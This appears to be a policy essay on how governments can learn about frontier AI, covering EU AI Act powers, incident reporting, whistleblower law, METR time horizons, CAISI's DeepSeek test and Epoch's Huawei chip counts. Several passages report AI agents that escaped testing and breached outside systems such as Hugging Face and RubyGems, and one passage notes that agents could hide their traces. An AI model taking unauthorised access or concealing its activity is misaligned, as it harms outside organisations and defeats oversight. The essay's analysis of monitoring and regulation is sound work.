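The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets the EU demand access to a model instead of waiting for a report. The EU can ask for access to the source code, the computers that run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). It can also inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

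These powers address several weaknesses of voluntary testing. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have, so Larch could not limit inspectors to the version with safeguards. It can also make the company turn off logging of the inspectors' activity, which would help keep test questions secret. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share staff or resources with a provider, or have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months.

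In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. In ordinary cases, a company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the office needed more resources, expertise and political backing to act immediately. Inspectors must also know what to ask for, which is difficult when a model has never been available outside the company.

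### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission's first big cases concern models that escaped from tests. They include the attack on Hugging Face and a test in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

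The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The pre-market exclusion may be relevant because an unreleased model ran most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. On that reading, an unreleased model is not yet a product, and the AI Office's powers over it are uncertain. The Commission takes a broader view, saying that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Bloomberg's sources suggested that treating the attacks as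 a failure to assess risks during internal research might get around the exemption.

A research exemption is sensible because scientists could do little if every failed experiment needed a regulator's attention, but this reason applies best to experiments that stay in the laboratory. Hugging Face had to deal with a real attack, whether or not the model was on sale. If the narrow reading of the AI Act is accepted, Larch could keep its most dangerous models outside the Act by never selling them.

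Even if the Commission wins the argument, some of its penalties will not suit the problem. It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the European market, but Larch's internal model is not on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model at issue and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company fixes the problem.

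The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness, because the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site where programmers share code. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). When OpenAI confirmed the intrusion in September, it said the agents had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

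A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv says EU rules required the report, but adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A list of example reportable incidents from the AI Office would help, and it could include any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, whatever the agents' goal.

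### What the law asks of employees

Employees may be the only people who can tell a government that a company has hidden something. SB 53 protects an "employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" who reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

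Employees who qualify have strong protections. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

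But many of the people who might notice a problem do not qualify. An engineer who trains Larch's models and sees the hospital results by chance would not, because assessing risk is not part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a violation to the authorities. However, Larch has not violated anything by waiting until May to send its summary, so that law would not protect the engineer for reporting the results sooner.

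A safety tester at Larch would qualify, but would have to judge whether the danger was specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. A tester who got this wrong would need to convince a court that the mistake was reasonable. If only four people had seen the results, an anonymous reporter would be fairly easy to identify. SB 53's special protections do not cover telling a journalist or a foreign testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The four people who told Reuters about disagreements inside OpenAI could not have relied on these protections, even if they worked at the company.

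New York's final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections and outside audits in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act, and those rules also protect contractors and former staff. Because the rules protect people who report breaches, European employees also need to know whether the Act covers a model still in testing.

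Relying on whistleblowers instead of a reporting duty means that employees have to risk their careers to tell the government something it could have required the company to report. Whistleblowing works better as a check on a clear duty, because an employee who knows that Larch had 72 hours to report a result can easily tell that it missed the deadline.

### Evaluators inside the company

The law that Amodei proposed in November would go further than those in California and New York. It would require outside testing and place evaluators inside frontier companies. Some other industries already have similar oversight. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with immediate access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit detailed plans and results before and during trials.

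An evaluator working in Larch's offices might hear about the hospital ability on 1 March, three months before the summary reached the states, but that would help the government only if the evaluator could pass the information on. In METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, the company could remove any non-public information from the published report. A law could instead give evaluators the right to send unedited findings to a named government body, and bar the company from ending their access for doing so.

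Evaluators who spend years in one company may come to share its assumptions, so the government should rotate them between companies. It should also choose and pay them itself, because evaluators whom a company chooses and pays have the same reasons to please it as other auditors have to please their clients.

Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would also have to let the evaluators in, and its promise of continuous access would become much harder to withdraw, whether or not the plan is an attempt at regulatory capture.

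### The case against more duties

Reporting would cost large AI developers a small share of their revenue, although cost is the first objection opponents of reporting laws raise. If Larch employed five people at $335,000 each to handle its reports, they would cost about $1.7 million a year, or less than 0.1 percent of its revenue. At a company just above the $500 million threshold, the same team would cost about 0.3 percent of revenue. Smaller frontier developers only have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models, such as the release date and intended uses. These two laws therefore give large companies little advantage over start-ups.

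The cost would rise if every state wrote its own definitions and deadlines. California and New York partly address this by letting their officials accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal standard. New York would still receive a copy of these reports, but California might not.

Leaks are a more serious concern. A report that explains how a model breaks into hospital computer systems would be valuable to criminals, and each government office that stores it gives them another target. The model's weights are even more sensitive, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. The risk of leaks is a good reason to keep reports short and to inspect models on the company's own computers, which the EU's rules allow, but it is a weaker reason to keep officials from learning that the ability exists.

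Officials may also be unable to understand what they receive. California sends these reports to Cal OES, its emergency services office, and New York sends them to a department that regulates banks and insurers. New York can charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so it could hire specialists without waiting for a bigger public budget. An office without specialists could also pass a report to a body that has them. RAISE expressly allows officials to share both incident reports and summaries of internal risks with other government bodies. The equivalent clause in SB 53 covers incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention the summaries, so Cal OES might be unsure whether it could share Larch's summary with a body that could interpret it.

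## Evidence a government can gather without the companies

Under reporting laws, officials must wait for companies to file information, but they can learn some facts about AI on their own. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to measure AI continuously, as they already measure inflation and traffic, instead of convening experts whenever they needed advice. Officials would test products on sale, follow benchmark scores and read research papers to work out how much computing power each advance had taken. Under this proposal, governments would see only what an ordinary customer could see, not companies' internal information.

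Gender Shades, a 2018 study, tested face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The products worked less well for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM updated its systems in response.

One of the two authors, Jack Clark, already worked at Anthropic in 2021, so he had a commercial interest in keeping governments out of companies' internal data. But he and his co-author also warned that if governments did not build their own capacity to measure AI, industry would pay for measurements that served its own interests. Britain and the United States have since set up testing bodies, but much of the continuous measurement comes from METR and from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, chips and data centres. Reading papers has become less useful because companies now publish little about how they train their largest models. Outsiders have also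 begun using satellite images and searching for traces of AI agents.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | What customers, including criminals, can do now | Models the company keeps to itself |
| Testing open-weight models | The same, with the safeguards removed if necessary | The developer's unpublished models |
| Estimating computing capacity | Roughly how much AI a company or country could train and run | What the chips are doing |
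| Searching the internet for agents' traces | That agents acted outside a company, even if their model is unreleased | Anything that happens on private networks |

Testing a released model still depends a little on its developer, which can close a tester's account or sell only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have copied it.

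### How long a task AI can finish

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes about half the time. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, and a six-month-old official assessment describes models with about a third of today's horizon.

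METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times to get each task's length. It then gives a model six attempts at each task, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results. If the model's horizon is *h*, its estimated chance of completing a task of length *t* is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*],

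where *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *k* were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80 percent chance on tasks of about seven hours, which is a better guide for anyone who needs the work done reliably. The hours describe how hard a task is, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

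The length of the horizon is much less certain than the rate of growth. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours on the older tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of those tasks were long enough to separate the best models, and METR called any result above 16 hours unreliable. The estimates also depend on the choice of statistical model, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

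Because METR publishes its code and data, outsiders can check its results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the current rate that is only about four months of progress. Officials can therefore rely on the measure more to judge how fast AI is improving than to judge exactly what it can do.

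Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling of task length early in the trend may therefore have meant less progress than a doubling does now.

The larger problem is that most jobs do not consist of well-specified software tasks. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

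Company data support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google report from internal use, both at 80 percent reliability. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam tested other people's extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, and the companies decided what counted as a task and as a success. Even so, a minister who took "27 hours" to mean three days of an employee's ordinary work would probably overestimate the models.

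### What Washington heard about China

American officials need to know how far Chinese AI lags behind, partly to decide which chips American companies may sell to China, but the companies advising them have disagreed.

In November 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this the same day to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia wanted to sell China more chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, with none sold in China. It also reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. Nvidia and its main Chinese competitor thus gave similar accounts, Nvidia because it wanted the restrictions lifted and Huawei because it wanted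 to promote its own chips.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had produced a model close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. He wanted stricter chip controls, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Two months later, OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

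A small American lead over China in AI could mean that chip export controls have failed and Nvidia might as well sell to China, or that every extra chip would help China catch up. Officials therefore need to know both how good Chinese models are and how much computing power China has, and they can investigate both without asking Nvidia, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Testing DeepSeek's model

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. It ran the model on cloud computers, so DeepSeek could neither refuse access nor see the questions. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and, to check that it had set the model up properly, first reproduced one of the company's published scores. It also chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick them by their results.

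CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's test scores below help explain the difference.

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
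| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the public tests, and beat it in mathematics, but trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two private ones. DeepSeek may have trained V4 on some of the public answers, just as other companies' models were trained on answers to SWE-bench Verified. The public science and mathematics tests are also so easy for current models that differences between them are hard to see. Either way, an official who saw only the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected would have thought the gap was much smaller.

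CAISI combined the tests by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, as one might for students and exam questions. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success on a task. V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task where V4 had a 50 percent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

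An eight-month lag also matters more when progress is fast. At METR's current doubling rate, a model eight months behind has less than a quarter of the leader's time horizon, and a model two months behind has about two thirds. This conversion is rough because CAISI tested more than software.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to lead, so it has an interest in finding DeepSeek behind. It can also publish tests of Chinese models while its reports on American ones are on hold. Still, it does publish findings that favour DeepSeek. CAISI announced that its earlier evaluation had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance and security, but in the April test V4 was cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. Because V4's parameters are public, anyone who doubts the result can repeat the public part of the test.

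CAISI's trend puts American models roughly eight months ahead in general, which is close to Amodei's estimate and gives little support to OpenAI's claim that the lead was narrowing. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. These estimates count against describing the gap as "nanoseconds", though they don't refute Huang's forecast that China will win eventually. Contrary to the argument's fourth premise, officials also corrected a developer's account, in a case where they did not need the developer's permission.

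### Counting Huawei's chips

Chip counts are harder to obtain than test scores because neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes a full inventory. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia.

Epoch AI's estimate in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) began with commercial satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Epoch excluded one zone of the site because its buildings had too little cooling for modern AI chips. In the other two zones, it found four buildings that could support 286 megawatts. It judged that three were running based on clues such as water vapour above a cooling tower, coloured smudges in the images where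 fans were turning, and cars parked in front of one building.

Epoch then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C does about 0.76 times the work of Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, so Horinger has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much.

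That percentage is uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2 even if the Colossus figure is exact. The method also relies partly on Huawei's own claims about the speed of its chips. But an error large enough to make the two sites equal would be hard to explain, and the gap is likely to grow. Epoch expects Horinger to grow by three quarters, to 141,000 H100s, by early 2028. It also found that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would rise about sixfold over the same period.

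Comparing two sites is a poor way to compare two countries. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which together would have about 60 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. National output is a better guide, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The commentator leonliao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, objects that Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by linking many of them into one system. This is a good objection to a comparison of single chips, but it is weaker against an estimate of total output, because better connections help Huawei use its chips without giving it more of them.

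The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion. It calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that Huawei now produces a twenty-fifth of what Nvidia does. A hundredfold increase from that level would give Huawei four times Nvidia's present output, so Nvidia would have to grow more than eightfold for the council's claim to hold. Different starting years or ways of counting might explain the discrepancy. Officials can rely on the finding that Huawei produces far less than Nvidia, but they should check how each figure was calculated before quoting it.

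In December 2025 the US government approved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. According to the council, the approval rested partly on fear of Huawei as a rival, although public data showed Huawei falling further behind. The direction of that trend was enough to matter for the decision. The council estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By Epoch's measure, that many chips would equal about 37 sites the size of Horinger.

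This is one of the better possible examples of the fifth premise, that errors in official assessments change decisions, but it is incomplete. President Trump also wanted a quarter of the revenue from the sales, so he might have approved them whatever he believed about Huawei. And if officials did overrate Huawei, their error was failing to use better evidence that was already public.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show how they are used. A company can use the same building to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a Chinese company can rent computers abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" rule requiring cloud providers to identify who rents their machines. At home, a government can do better than Epoch by asking the electricity company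 how much power a site draws.

### Traces that agents leave

Chips and product tests reveal little about how a company's agents behave when they escape its control. Two researchers found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki by searching the internet. This method can detect a model that no customer has used, because even a private model's agents can leave edits, accounts and messages on other people's websites.

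Searching for traces of AI agents is slow and patchy. The researchers found the wiki edits about three months after the first one. A search cannot reach private networks, and an agent that hid its activity would be harder to find than one that edited a public site thousands of times. Even text that looks machine-written does not establish whose agent left it, so investigators may still need a company's logs or its admission. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a company has its agents under control.

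Governments could make such discoveries more likely by running decoy websites and recording what visits them, as security researchers already do to study hackers. They could also set up an office to take reports from website owners, since the wiki's moderator was deleting the agents' pages well before the researchers noticed them.

### Who pays the measurers

A government that relies on METR and Epoch instead of the developers should know what the developers give those organisations. METR says it has accepted free access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so even its tests of models sold to the public may depend partly on the companies' goodwill. METR also chooses which models to test, and tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record.

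Epoch AI has had a more direct conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. This is little reason to doubt a count of cooling towers in Inner Mongolia, but it would matter if Epoch were estimating whether OpenAI had fallen behind. Epoch's best protection against suspicion is that it publishes the dates of its images and a spreadsheet of its calculations, so a sceptic can change an assumption and recalculate the result.

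Governments could remove much of the dependence cheaply by funding evaluators such as METR. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, half of CAISI's regular annual budget. If a government paid for the computing used to test released models, it would also learn the results of tests that a company might not have wanted to support. The government would have to let METR publish findings that embarrassed the government, or it would only replace one interested sponsor with another.

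### The model that nobody outside can test

None of these methods covers a company's best internal model or how much that model speeds up research. METR needed Anthropic's consent to study them. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Readers cannot check that figure against the removed evidence, much of which METR acknowledges had several plausible interpretations.

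Officials without such access can only extrapolate. If the best public model has a 27-hour horizon and a company's internal model is six months ahead, METR's trend implies an internal horizon of about 86 hours. If the internal model is only six weeks ahead, as Mythos was when Anthropic announced it, the implied horizon is about 36 hours. Officials would have to guess how far ahead the internal model is, and they would miss any sudden jump, the development they would most want to know about.

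Outside evidence can still make it harder for a company to misreport its hardware. Barnett proposes that governments require developers to report their stocks of hardware as well as their models' abilities. An official could then compare a reported stock with satellite images and electricity use. If a company declared 100,000 chips at a site with power and cooling for 300,000, the official would not know what the extra capacity was for, but could ask the company to explain it.
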